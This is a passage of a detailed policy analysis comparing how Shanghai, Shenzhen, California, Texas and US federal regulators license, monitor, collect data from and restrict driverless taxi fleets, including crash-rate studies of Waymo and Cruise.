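An operator entering demonstration operation in Shanghai may start with at most five vehicles and then add at most 30 at a time. The rules set no minimum interval between additions. Reaching 1,000 cars, enough to match Waymo in San Francisco, would take 34 additions, or almost three years at one a month. Every car also needs its own temporary plate and operating certificate, so the authorities can stop a fleet from growing by issuing no more of them. The central government used the same kind of power when it suspended new permits nationwide after the Wuhan stall.

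Shanghai's fleets are still small. According to the municipal government, 13 companies held demonstration-operation licenses for 192 vehicles at the end of 2025, about 15 each, and had completed about 556,000 passenger orders. At its September 2025 rate in California, Waymo would complete that many trips in about 17 days. The cap cannot fully explain the small fleets, because a company that had added one full batch could have been running 35 cars. Small zones and weekday-only hours also limit how many cars a company can usefully run, and the cars are expensive.

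Adding vehicles in batches makes sense because one fault can affect a whole fleet at once, and three hundred stalled cars could close a district where thirty would be a nuisance. But a batch limit protects the public only if somebody studies how the existing cars are doing before allowing more. The consultation draft of the 2026 measures required only filing documents and updating the safety declaration to change the number of vehicles during demonstration. That is a light review for a change that increases the consequences of a shared fault.

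Taxi companies have a secure place in this system. Three of the first eight permit holders, Dazhong, Qiangsheng and Jinjiang, were taxi operators, according to DIGITIMES. The city's rules require either the operator or its partner to hold a road-transport license, and the 2026 draft would require partners to sign an agreement dividing liability. A software company can therefore partner with a licensed taxi firm instead of getting its own license, which most likely explains why Pony.ai works with Jinjiang and Baidu's Apollo Go works with Dazhong. Partnership also gives the taxi companies, though not necessarily their drivers, a share in a business that might otherwise replace them.

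China Daily's *Shanghai model sets pace for robotaxi services* reports that the Dazhong service runs on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in an area of about 25 square kilometers. Passengers must get in and out at one of about 70 fixed stops. An earlier Dazhong and Apollo Go trial in Jiading, which began with a permit in April 2023, had safety drivers in the cars.

National counts of test licenses are much larger, but they are a poor guide to the number of robotaxis because they include trucks and cars that never carry a passenger. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* attributes that number to the industry ministry and describes the licenses as issued "in 2026", but it is almost certainly a running total. The Ministry of Public Security had already counted 16,000 test licenses and 32,000 kilometers of open test roads in August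 2024, and the new figure is reported alongside 57,000 kilometers of roads.

### What Shenzhen's amendment allows

Article 17 of Shenzhen's regulations, as amended effective July 1, 2026, provides that the city government "may" choose some districts, or the whole city, in which to explore opening all roads to testing and demonstration application. The city government may also explore pilots of commercial operation. A district that opens its roads must write detailed measures and get the city's approval, and the city must write its own measures for citywide opening. These provisions are narrower than the reading in Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026), though that reading is a natural one.

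Article 17 does not give any company the right to carry passengers. The operator still needs a road-transport business license and each car needs a transport certificate, and the transport department has to set the entry conditions for both. The traffic police still decide where driverless cars may run. The amendment removes a legal obstacle to a citywide service, but several officials can still refuse it.

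Shenzhen could admit a robotaxi to ordinary registration within the city without waiting for the ministry, a power Shanghai seems to lack. Shenzhen's regulations allow a car to be sold and registered there if it appears in either the national catalogue or the city's own. The city's industry department compiles the local catalogue, listing a model after an outside laboratory has tested it against local standards. The department may also restrict where and how a listed model operates.

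Shenzhen had paid pilots before the amendment. Bao'an district licensed one in January 2024, a month after Nansha in Guangzhou and five months after Beijing approved Pony.ai's driverless rides, according to China Daily. Jiangmen, a smaller city in the same province, has detailed entry conditions that would make it hard for a new company to start there. Under rules in force since September 25, 2026, an applicant for a paid passenger pilot must hold at least 20 test plates or registrations in China and have completed 200,000 kilometers of testing and 100,000 of demonstration, with at least 10,000 passengers carried.

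### Waymo and California's two agencies

The California Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses limousines and Uber, set up two pilot programs for automated passenger service in 2018 and two deployment programs in November 2020. Each program required companies to first hold a particular permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles.

| Commission program | Department permit needed first | Person at the wheel | Fares |
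|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | Yes | No |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | No | No |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | No | Yes |

Waymo received the department's first driverless testing permit in October 2018 and a permit to deploy cars with a safety driver in September 2021. In February 2022 the commission let Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver, and that November it let the company offer free rides without one. Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides, and on August 10, 2023, the commission voted three to one to allow this throughout San Francisco at any hour.

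A company again needs approval from both agencies to carry paying passengers in new territory. The commission added Los Angeles and part of the peninsula south of San Francisco to Waymo's service area in March 2024. In November 2025 the department approved a far larger area covering much of the Bay Area and Southern California, but Waymo could not sell driverless rides in the added places until the commission also approved. The commission opened a proceeding in August 2025 to revise its rules.

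Engineers at one agency judge the driving, while the commission checks whether a passenger alone in a car can get help, report a problem or get out safely. To get a deployment permit, a company must give the commission a passenger safety plan, and it also needs the commission's ordinary license for charter carriers. In Shanghai, police, industry and transport officials consider similar questions in one working group.

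By June 2026, only three companies had ever completed this route and received a driverless deployment permit from the department, according to the California Assembly. Cruise had lost its permit and Waymo had kept its own, but it is unclear from the Assembly's figures whether one or two companies still held one. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in the state from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. They carried passengers for 32.3 million of those miles, so almost half of the driving earned no fares.

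### San Francisco's objections

In its January 2023 letter, the county transportation authority focused mainly on traffic. It reported that the known failures clustered downtown, at intersections, on streets with buses or bicycle routes, and on the 12% of the city's streets that account for more than 68% of severe and fatal crashes. The authority thought the public was seeing only a fraction of the stops, because most reports came late at night, when few people were around to notice a stationary car, and many witnesses would not think to call 911.

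The city's transport agencies wanted limited deployments that would grow as the companies showed good results, rather than a permanent ban. Shanghai had just written a similar approach into its own rules. The commission instead approved the service without a limit on the number of cars.

The city's arguments had little weight because the commission's safety goal for the program was to protect the robotaxis' passengers, and the city was mainly concerned about stalled robotaxis blocking buses and fire engines. The department, which did have authority over operation on the road, had already issued its permit. Both agencies could therefore do their jobs without either giving San Francisco's main complaint a full hearing.

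The commission could argue that a state cannot sensibly let each city decide which taxis may cross its boundary, and that the evidence was weak because reports from emergency calls and social media gave no reliable rate of failures. But the companies had the records that would have shown the rate, and California did not then require deployed fleets to report such stops.

Problems with Cruise, which won approval at the same meeting as Waymo, soon strengthened the objections. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The department could formally only suspend or revoke the permit, so it negotiated with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. In 2024, responding to San Francisco's public safety officials, the legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777, which requires each company to have an emergency telephone line and lets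 emergency officials order cars to avoid an area. Since April 2026 the department has also been able to reduce a company's fleet itself, either overall or in a particular area. San Francisco lost the permit decision but later obtained part of what it had asked for, including the possibility of a fleet limit.

California can now cap a fleet, but the department must first find a reason to act and then impose the restriction, and the fleet can grow while it delays. In Shanghai a company needs permission to expand its fleet, so official delay keeps the fleet small. A cautious official and a careless one will therefore produce much the same fleet in Shanghai for a while, whereas the result in California depends heavily on how closely the department is paying attention.

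### One authorization in Texas

Waymo began carrying paying passengers in Austin in March 2025, through Uber's app, when Texas required no special authorization. Since May 2026 it has needed an authorization, which covers the whole state. Unlike the California commission, Texas does not review driverless passenger service separately, and the 2017 law prohibits cities from regulating how automated vehicles operate.

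An operator that runs its own booking service may need the ordinary ride-hailing license that Texas issues to companies such as Uber. Tesla obtained one in August 2025. The license covers the ride-hailing business and does not show that a car can drive itself. Texas also does not require companies to expand their fleets in stages, so a company can grow from ten cars to a thousand as quickly as it can buy and maintain them.

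Texas thus allows the fast expansion that San Francisco feared, and more passengers get the service sooner. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, faster expansion in Shanghai might prevent some of the crashes that happen during each month the city spends adding 30 cars. But a regulator has to choose the pace before robotaxis have driven enough miles for it to know whether they are safer.

### Cars without steering wheels

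The United States does have a federal fleet cap, but it applies to cars designed without required equipment. The manufacturer of such a car can get a temporary exemption from NHTSA by showing, for instance, that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. An exemption on that ground lasts up to two years, can be renewed, and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

NHTSA granted Nuro an exemption in February 2020 for a small, slow delivery vehicle with no room for people, so it did not need a windshield to protect an occupant or mirrors for a driver. Exemptions for passenger vehicles have been harder to get. General Motors petitioned in 2018 and again in 2022 to exempt cars without steering wheels, but NHTSA granted neither petition.

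In August 2025 NHTSA exempted Zoox's vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, under a program for research and demonstration. The agency had originally used the program for imported vehicles and opened it to American-built ones that year. The exemption did not cover commercial service, and Zoox's rides in Las Vegas were free when they began a month later. Its petition for a commercial exemption was still pending in March 2026.

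A limit of 2,500 cars a year is generous for a fleet of today's size, since Waymo had about 3,000 cars in the whole country in February 2026. But it is too low to justify a factory line for a car with no driver's seat, which is why the House voted in 2017 to raise it in stages to 100,000. The cap also has an odd effect on safety, because it restricts cars without steering wheels even if their software is excellent, while companies can build any number of cars with steering wheels even if the software is mediocre.

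Shenzhen's regulations make a similar distinction, with less room for exceptions. A Level 4 car must have a manual mode and the controls to use it, unless it is of a special type or for a special use, while any Level 5 car may omit them. If a car stalls, police officers or recovery crews can drive it away if it has controls, but otherwise they have to tow or push it.

### How many cars one person may watch

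Shanghai requires one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with approval, when highly automated vehicles operate in testing and demonstration with no safety officer aboard. The rule apparently covers paid service, because the consultation draft defined testing and demonstration to include all four stages. Jiangmen also requires at least one officer for every three cars, and each officer must have 40 hours of professional training and 50 hours of remote-control practice.

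California requires remote staff to be licensed and trained, but its rules do not appear to set a ratio of staff to cars, so companies decide how many people they need. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey, who had asked American operators about their remote staff, that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time. Waymo had around 3,000 cars, so each assistant covered about 43. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

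A car that follows Pony.ai's 2025 Shanghai timetable runs for 70 hours a week. A hundred such cars would need 175 full-time safety officers at one officer per car, about 58 at one per three cars, and four at Waymo's ratio. Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 cars. Shanghai's rule would not allow that ratio if the assistants had to serve as the required safety officers.

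The jobs differ, however, because a Waymo assistant responds to requests from the software and does not have to watch the car. People may be unable to meet China's requirement to keep watching, since someone who watches a car drive for hours without incident will probably stop watching carefully.

Waymo's ratio of staff to cars is most doubtful when many cars need help at once. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. Waymo later said that a rush of these requests had caused delays, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A company could easily staff for an average of one request per car per day, but that staffing could fall short if several hundred cars sent requests in the same ten minutes. A regulator could require a company to show how many simultaneous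 requests it can answer, which would be better than requiring a fixed ratio or none.

If the network connection fails, even one officer per car cannot help remotely, and someone has to go to the car. Shanghai's measures require the company to send staff to the scene within 15 minutes of a failure if the car cannot continue. The consultation draft had allowed two hours. The deadline applies to when staff set out, so a crew that leaves on time complies even if it takes an hour to arrive.

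The deadline also covers road testing and demonstration application, the stages before companies can charge fares. The draft left demonstration operation to separate rules from 2022, which set no response time. Unless individual permits set one, paying passengers have a weaker guarantee of rescue than volunteers on free trials.

California requires a company to answer a call from emergency crews within 30 seconds, but its rules do not appear to set a deadline for anyone to reach the car. Crews are also allowed to move a car themselves or direct the company to move it, which may be quicker than waiting for its staff. The company must later report how many minutes an immobilized car stood before a person drove it.

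## What data regulators receive and what the public can check

Chinese officials receive far more data from driverless cars than American officials do, but Americans can use published data to check the safety of their fleets much more thoroughly than Chinese residents can. When a driverless car blocks a lane in California, the company reports it to the state afterward. Chinese cities also collect data while the cars are moving.

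### What the cars send in China

The national trial rules of 2021 require a test car to continuously send the authorities at least its identity, position, speed, acceleration and direction, and whether a person or the software is driving. The car also records, but does not have to send, what its sensors detected and how it responded, the state of its lights, video from outside and inside, remote commands and faults.

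Shenzhen has extended the duty to connect to a government supervision platform from trial cars to cars on sale. The traffic police's registration measures, in force since March 1, 2026, cover Level 3 and Level 4 cars used in the city. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the manufacturer or seller must connect the car to the platform and make sure it uploads the required safety data before the car can be registered. Shenzhen's amended regulations impose the same duty at the time of sale, but leave the supervising departments to specify the data.

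The duty to connect to the platform was in place before the platform was finished. Shenzhen's regulations have required the city to build one since 2022, but GMT8 Press' *Shenzhen* (2026) reports that the city's work plan of March 2026 still included promoting its construction. At least part of it probably exists, because a draft of the citywide trial rules proposed handling applications, approvals and supervision through it.

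Shanghai's current measures require companies to send data continuously to the city's automated-driving platform. If transmission fails or becomes abnormal, the company must suspend its activities until it has fixed the problem. Without this rule, a company could avoid scrutiny by disconnecting. The consultation draft was stricter, requiring a technical body to confirm the repair before the cars could resume. It also required Level 4 cars to store data on board during a network failure, so that the data would be delayed but not lost.

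The draft is also the fullest public account of what Shanghai wants to receive. Besides real-time status, companies would have to upload the original data from certain events:

- the automated system switches off, or asks a person to take over
- the car begins a maneuver to reach a minimal risk condition
- the automated system or the vehicle has a serious failure
- the car collides with something, or comes close to it

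For each event, the upload would include sensor data from several angles, the car's position and movement, and the steering and braking commands. The company would first have to remove personal and classified information, so officials would see a copy the company had processed.

Other cities are working out their own formats. A Guangzhou industry association circulated a draft data interface for supervision platforms in January 2025. A Chengdu association's 2025 standard has separate requirements for automated cars, low-speed driverless vehicles and connected vehicles. Association standards are voluntary unless a permit or regulation refers to them. A company operating in several cities may have to send each one much the same data in a different format.

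### Whether anyone looks at it

Shanghai's test cars would have sent the platform about five billion records in 2025, at an average speed of 25 kilometers an hour and a rate of one record a second. Officials cannot read that many, so the value of the data depends on software that picks out the important records and people who follow up on them.

Under Shanghai's draft, a technical body would assess a company's distance, hours and safety events during a trial stage. Before the company moved to the next stage, the body would use the uploaded records to judge whether the cars had encountered enough kinds of traffic situations, how safely they drove on roads of each risk level, and how reliable the system was. These measures are a much better basis for advancing a company than distance alone. Police can also use the records after a crash. Shenzhen's regulations treat data from the car, roadside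 equipment and the platform as important evidence of responsibility, and Huzhou and Jiaxing, two cities in Zhejiang province, have similar provisions.

This shows what officials may do with the data, but there is little evidence that they have acted on a live feed. No Chinese city appears to have published a case in which officials spotted a dangerous pattern on a platform and intervened before the company or the public raised the alarm. The Wuhan stall would have been easy to see in position data, but published sources don't show whether officials first learned of it that way. The most certain use of Shanghai's feed is to detect when a car has stopped transmitting, a simple check that a computer can do.

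The central government seems unsure that companies keep good records. In August 2026 four agencies began a year-long enforcement campaign on vehicle quality, which includes checking whether companies retain complete logs for investigators. Under Shanghai's draft, the platform's operator would also provide companies with driving data for developing their systems. That may help the operator pay for the platform, but it would make the supervised companies its customers.

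### The recorder in the car

A conventional crash recorder saves speed and braking data for a few seconds around an impact. An automated car also needs to record whether a person or the system was driving, because this may decide who is responsible. China's mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers both the system's operation and specific events. Xinjiang's trial rules of September 2026 require test cars to meet it. A 2025 association standard aimed at police describes how to use the data in crash investigations.

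Local rules set how much data companies must record and how long they must keep it. Shenzhen requires a record of at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure, including the car's position, driving mode and video from inside and outside. Companies must keep the data for at least 30 days. Jining, in Shandong province, also requires 90 seconds but makes companies keep the data for a year.

Shenzhen's rule sets no minimum recording time after a crash, though a driverless car can do further harm once it has hit someone. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian it had already struck, and Cruise did not make the dragging clear to regulators. Yantai, in Shandong, requires low-speed driverless vehicles to record the 90 seconds before a crash and the 30 seconds after it. Chongqing's regulations also cover both periods.

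The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would give police a national basis for obtaining such records. Under Article 98, when a crash happens with the automated system active, the traffic police could take the relevant vehicle data and gather other evidence. The manufacturer, the importer or a body acting for them would have to cooperate, and only qualified institutions could carry out technical examinations. The article deals with crash investigations, so it would not create a live national feed. (Courts can already order companies to produce event records in a lawsuit.)

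A planned mandatory standard comes closer to a national feed. It would set out how cars, company platforms and a national supervision platform exchange data about safety events, including how cars are registered, how data is formatted and how events are reported. It would apply to ordinary cars with driver assistance as well as automated ones. Drafting has only begun, and the project received its number on September 30, 2026, with an 18-month schedule, so the standard is unlikely to be ready before the spring of 2028. Because it links the national platform to company platforms, the ministry might receive data only after it has passed through the company's servers. In that case, a city feed straight from the car would still be a useful check.

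### Reports after an event in China

Live data show that a car stopped suddenly but not why, so Chinese cities rely on the company's explanation. Shanghai requires a company to suspend the relevant activities and report within 24 hours if a crash injures or kills someone, sets off an airbag or certain other safety devices, or causes major public concern. The company must submit its analysis within five days. Pingshan requires an initial report within 12 hours, or within one hour if the outcome is especially serious.

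Companies also file routine reports. In Shanghai, companies testing on the road report every June and December, and those carrying people or goods report every quarter. Tianjin requires a report every six months and a final one within a month after a trial ends. Companies have an incentive to present these reports favorably, but Shanghai's officials can check the distances and events in them against the data the cars sent.

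### The federal crash order

NHTSA does not receive live data from driverless taxis. It relies mainly on the Standing General Order, issued in June 2021 and amended for the third time in 2025, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash because the software had handed over control or switched off a moment earlier.

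A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Before the amendment it had one day. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA publishes the reports as a downloadable file, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. Most operators of driverless cars let the public read the account. In 2025 Tesla withheld it for its robotaxi crashes in Austin, so the public file listed those crashes without a description of how they happened.

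According to the California Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles in the year before June 2026. Since 2021 they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious, and two deaths. California accounts for 1,352 crashes, Arizona for 435 and Texas for 237. Reports may have risen because the cars are getting worse or simply because there are more of them. The order does not require companies to report how far they drove, so the totals don't show which. The totals also don't account for fault, so a car that another driver hits at a red light counts the same as one that runs the light.

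California used to depend partly on the federal order for crash reports, because only companies with testing permits had to report crashes to the state. Under the April 2026 rules, companies with any kind of permit must do so, using the federal format. Inside Global Tech points out that the state and federal duties overlap, which adds to companies' costs. But companies must keep reporting to California, the state with the most reported crashes, even if Washington abolishes its own requirement.

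### Why California stopped counting disengagements

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how many miles they drove in automated mode and how often that mode disengaged because the technology failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. Newspapers ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, which for years was the best-known statistic about self-driving cars.

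The ranking by miles per disengagement was close to meaningless. In the 2019 reports, Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with one disengagement every 18,050 miles against one every 13,219. But Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles. One more disengagement would have lowered Baidu's figure to about 15,500.

The reports' bad incentives were a bigger problem than their weak statistics. A good test driver takes over early, but each takeover made the company look less capable. A company could improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban streets or by deciding that a takeover had not been necessary for safety. Waymo said in 2020 that the measure gave little insight into its abilities. The reports covered only testing, so they left out paid driverless service, where the risk to the public was greatest.

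The California DMV has replaced the disengagement report with four measures. The Assembly's paper gives the definitions:

| Measure | What counts | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until a person retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the automated system from driving reliably, and the test driver takes over | Testing and deployment |
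| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second cuts the speed by 3 m/s or more, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
| Vehicle miles traveled | The total distance driven | Testing and deployment |

Reports on stuck cars matter most to a city. Until now, the department has learned about stuck cars from social media and the news. Each report must give the road's speed limit, what the company tried before sending someone, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railroad tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. The last item would have been especially useful during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

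However, the definition may miss much of what happened that night, because Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips and returned to the depot. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives off on its own is probably not an immobilization under the rule, since nobody had to drive or retrieve it. A simpler measure, such as every stop in a traffic lane longer than two minutes without an obvious cause, would have captured these stops as well as immobilizations.

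Hard braking is on the list because other drivers run into cars that stop without warning. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated vehicle crashes that companies reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* that the Assembly cites. NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars for braking inappropriately and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. A car meets the fairly low threshold if it brakes at about half the force of gravity for six-tenths of a second, which slows it by a little under 7 miles an hour. A company must also report where the car braked and what kind of object triggered the braking, so the department could notice, for instance, if one company's cars kept braking for steam from manholes. But Waymo's paid driverless service runs under a deployment permit and does not have to report these events.

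The system-failure measure is narrower than the one it replaces. If the test driver grabs the wheel because the software is about to turn into the path of a truck, the event may not count, since nothing may have malfunctioned. Such errors of judgment are among the most important things a test can reveal. The department has dropped a number that companies could manipulate, but it has also lost some information that no other public report contains.

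### Trade secrets

Companies have fought hardest to withhold documents that explain how their cars make decisions. In January 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's driverless permit application in response to a public records request. The disputed passages covered how the cars handle certain emergencies, what happens if a car leaves its approved area, and how Waymo analyzes crashes. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo the next month, and the passages stayed secret.

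The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the fields that the agency withholds from its published crash data. Tesla told the court in 2025 that competitors could use the information to judge how well each version of its software worked. The public would also want it, since safety researchers could check whether a new version crashes less than the old one. Reuters requested the city of Austin's correspondence with Tesla about robotaxis, and in 2025 Tesla asked Texas's attorney general to let the city withhold it.

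A company has a good claim to secrecy over source code or the design of a planning algorithm, but a weaker one over a description of a collision on a public street, which passers-by may have filmed. California's new rules will give regulators much more technical material, because the safety case requires a detailed account of the system. Companies worried that outside reviewers would leak it, and the department answered that contracts would bind reviewers to confidentiality. Officials will therefore know more about the cars, but the public may not.

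### How American fleets compare with human drivers

Even with these gaps, researchers can use the federal data to estimate crash rates. The largest published study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), is by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers all of the company's driving without anyone at the wheel through January 2025. The researchers took the crashes from the NHTSA reports and the miles from Waymo's public website, then compared the resulting rates with police crash records for human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places.

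Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes with injuries, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with serious injuries. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 85% lower, but there were few of them, so the range of plausible values is wide, from 39% to 99%. The largest reduction was at intersections, where crashes between vehicles that injured someone were 96% less common. Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash.

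Unreported crashes complicate any comparison of robotaxis with human drivers. NHTSA estimates that American drivers fail to report to the police about 32% of crashes with injuries and 60% of those with only property damage, while Waymo reports nearly every scrape because the order requires it. Comparing all crashes would therefore make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are, and correcting for unreported crashes adds uncertainty. The study therefore concentrates on more serious outcomes, such as airbag deployments, which are harder for either side to leave out.

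Insurance records don't depend on police reports. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found nine for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26 over the same distance. People generally file a liability claim only when they blame the insured car, so counting claims comes closer to measuring fault.

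Researchers outside the industry have been more cautious. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Jiayu Joyce Chen and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, compared Waymo and Cruise with Uber drivers on San Francisco's streets, leaving out freeways. Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's had more. Chen and Shladover warned that the samples were too small to show which was safer.

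Cruise had announced in 2023 that over its first million driverless miles it had about half as many collisions as human ride-hailing drivers. The two results can differ because they use different human benchmarks, and whoever chooses the benchmark has great influence over the result. Cruise's benchmark came from a study with the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech that used sensor data to find even minor bumps and put the human rate at about 65 crashes per million miles. The Berkeley benchmark used crashes that Uber had reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, and those reports would miss many minor bumps.

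| Study | Driverless driving covered | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (Waymo) | Waymo, 56.7 million miles | Police-reported crashes on similar roads | Significantly fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes |
| Di Lillo and colleagues (Swiss Re and Waymo) | Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Insurance claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
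| Chen and Shladover (Berkeley) | Waymo and Cruise, San Francisco, March 2022 to August 2023 | Uber drivers' crashes in the city | Waymo lower, Cruise higher, samples too small for a conclusion |
| Cruise | Cruise, 1 million miles | Sensor data from human ride-hailing drivers | About half as many collisions |

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers is now strong. Waymo employees wrote the largest studies, but the gap is too wide for an error in the benchmark to explain easily. Outsiders can download the crash reports and repeat the calculation, though they have had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. California's new requirement to report miles should let the state check that figure, at least for driving within its borders.

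There is not yet enough evidence to compare death rates. A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average driver, and Waymo had reported 127 million by September 2025. The results also cover only one company's cars in a few cities, and Cruise's record shows that companies with permits from the same department can differ in safety.

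### What is public about Chinese fleets

There appears to be no comparable study of a Chinese fleet, with published miles, a clear definition of a crash and a human benchmark that others can check. Baidu said in 2024 that its robotaxis' rate of insurance claims was one-fourteenth that of human drivers. That is in line with Swiss Re's findings for Waymo and may well be true, but outsiders cannot test it without the data on claims and miles.

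Cities publish figures on the size of the industry, which show how quickly the trials are growing but not whether one operator crashes more often than another. Shanghai's official report for 2025 comes from the working group that both promotes and supervises connected vehicles. It opens with the city's national firsts, from automated bus lines to driverless test permits.

Shanghai already has most of the data a safety study would need. Its test cars drove nearly as far in 2025 as the Waymo cars in Swiss Re's study, and the platform should hold the distance, driving mode and safety events for each car. The city could publish crashes per million kilometers by company without revealing routes or faces. Technical difficulties remain, such as separating driverless trips from those with staff on board. Publication would also embarrass whichever local company had the highest crash rate, and cities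 competing to attract the industry may not want that.

### Who may see Chinese driving data

Chinese law limits access to the raw records. Shenzhen requires companies to keep the data on servers in mainland China and to get approval before sending any abroad. National rules from 2021 class some automotive data as "important", including geographic information about sensitive sites such as military zones, and video from outside the car that shows faces or license plates. Companies need a government security assessment before they export such data.

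In 2026, eight departments issued new guidelines on exporting automotive data (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The guidelines list nine kinds of situation that qualify for exemptions and give more specific criteria for identifying important data in automated driving. They are meant to make routine transfers easier, but a foreign researcher who wants raw crash video would still face a difficult application.

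Mapping law also restricts the use of data within China. Chinese law treats a car that measures a street's exact shape and coordinates as surveying it, which requires a license. Since October 1, 2026, Shanghai's surveying regulations have required cars that collect geographic information for maps or navigation to send it directly to an organization qualified to make electronic navigation maps. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Shanghai Intelligent Connected Vehicle Surveying and Mapping Geographic Information Security Management Guidelines* (2025) apply security requirements from the car to the cloud. Two mandatory national standards on the subject will take effect in October 2027. A Chinese university team that wanted to reconstruct a crash from laser scans and exact coordinates would probably need a licensed partner.

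These restrictions also affect foreign companies. MacroPolo's *Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a choice Tesla faced while waiting for China to approve its latest driving software. It could train the software abroad, where it had better computers, or in China, where the local data had to stay. An American rule restricts Chinese driving systems in the United States out of similar distrust.

Security concerns explain why China does not release raw video and precise locations, but not why it does not publish crash rates, which contain neither. Secrecy law may still discourage officials from publishing the rates, because those who are unsure whether a table counts as "important data" have little to gain from releasing it.

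### The same collision in three places

Suppose a driverless taxi carrying a paying passenger hits a cyclist at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday. An ambulance takes the cyclist to the hospital with a broken wrist. No airbag goes off, and the taxi stops at the curb. The table shows the data each regulator should have if everyone follows the rules.

| Time after the crash | Shanghai's working group | Pingshan's working group | California DMV | NHTSA |
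|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Live position, speed and driving mode, and possibly sensor data from the event | Live data through the platform, with no written report due yet | Nothing from the company unless the department asks | Nothing |
| One day | The company's first report, with the activity suspended | The company's first report, due after 12 hours | Perhaps a police notice, if an officer saw dangerous driving | Nothing, because the company has five days |
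| One month | The company's analysis, due on the fifth day, and the uploaded records | The company's crash reports and the platform record | A crash report in the federal format, plus any video it requested | The full crash report |

The Chinese entries for the first hour hold only if the feed is working and someone is looking at it. A broken wrist would probably not trigger Pingshan's one-hour deadline. Shenzhen's minimum period for keeping the on-board recording is also nearly over by the end of the month, although the owner of a driverless car must separately preserve information about the crash.

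California's Department of Motor Vehicles may request video and data showing the car's speed, braking and steering, as well as its distance from the person or object it was approaching. A police officer who sees a violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. But the department receives the video only if an official requests it, and in the first days after a crash, officials may know of it only from the police or the news.

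After a month or two, the cyclist in San Francisco could probably find the crash in NHTSA's public file, with the company's name, the car's speed and, unless the company had withheld it, an account of what happened. The cyclist in Shanghai could ask the police handling the case for information, but other Shanghai residents would have to rely on a news report, if there was one.

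## Restricting, suspending and restoring permission after a failure

When a driverless fleet fails, a regulator has to decide which cars must stop, for how long, and what the company must do to resume service. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's driverless permits and published its reasons. In December 2025 a power cut left Waymo's taxis blocking streets in the same city, and no regulator restricted the company. In March 2026 more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stalled in Wuhan. The service there stopped the next day, and the central government reportedly froze new permits across the country, but neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have published the cause.

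### Cruise agrees to halve its fleet

In August 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend or revoke a permit, but it needed the company's agreement for anything milder. On August 18, a day after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck, the department asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night (Mission Local, 2023). The limit was to last until the department had finished investigating and Cruise had taken corrective action, according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*.

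A negotiated limit is fast because nobody has to prove a violation first, but it has no legal force. If Cruise had run more than 50 cars during the day, the department could have responded only with the suspension it was trying to avoid. Halving the fleet also did not change how each remaining car behaved in an emergency.

### The collision of October 2

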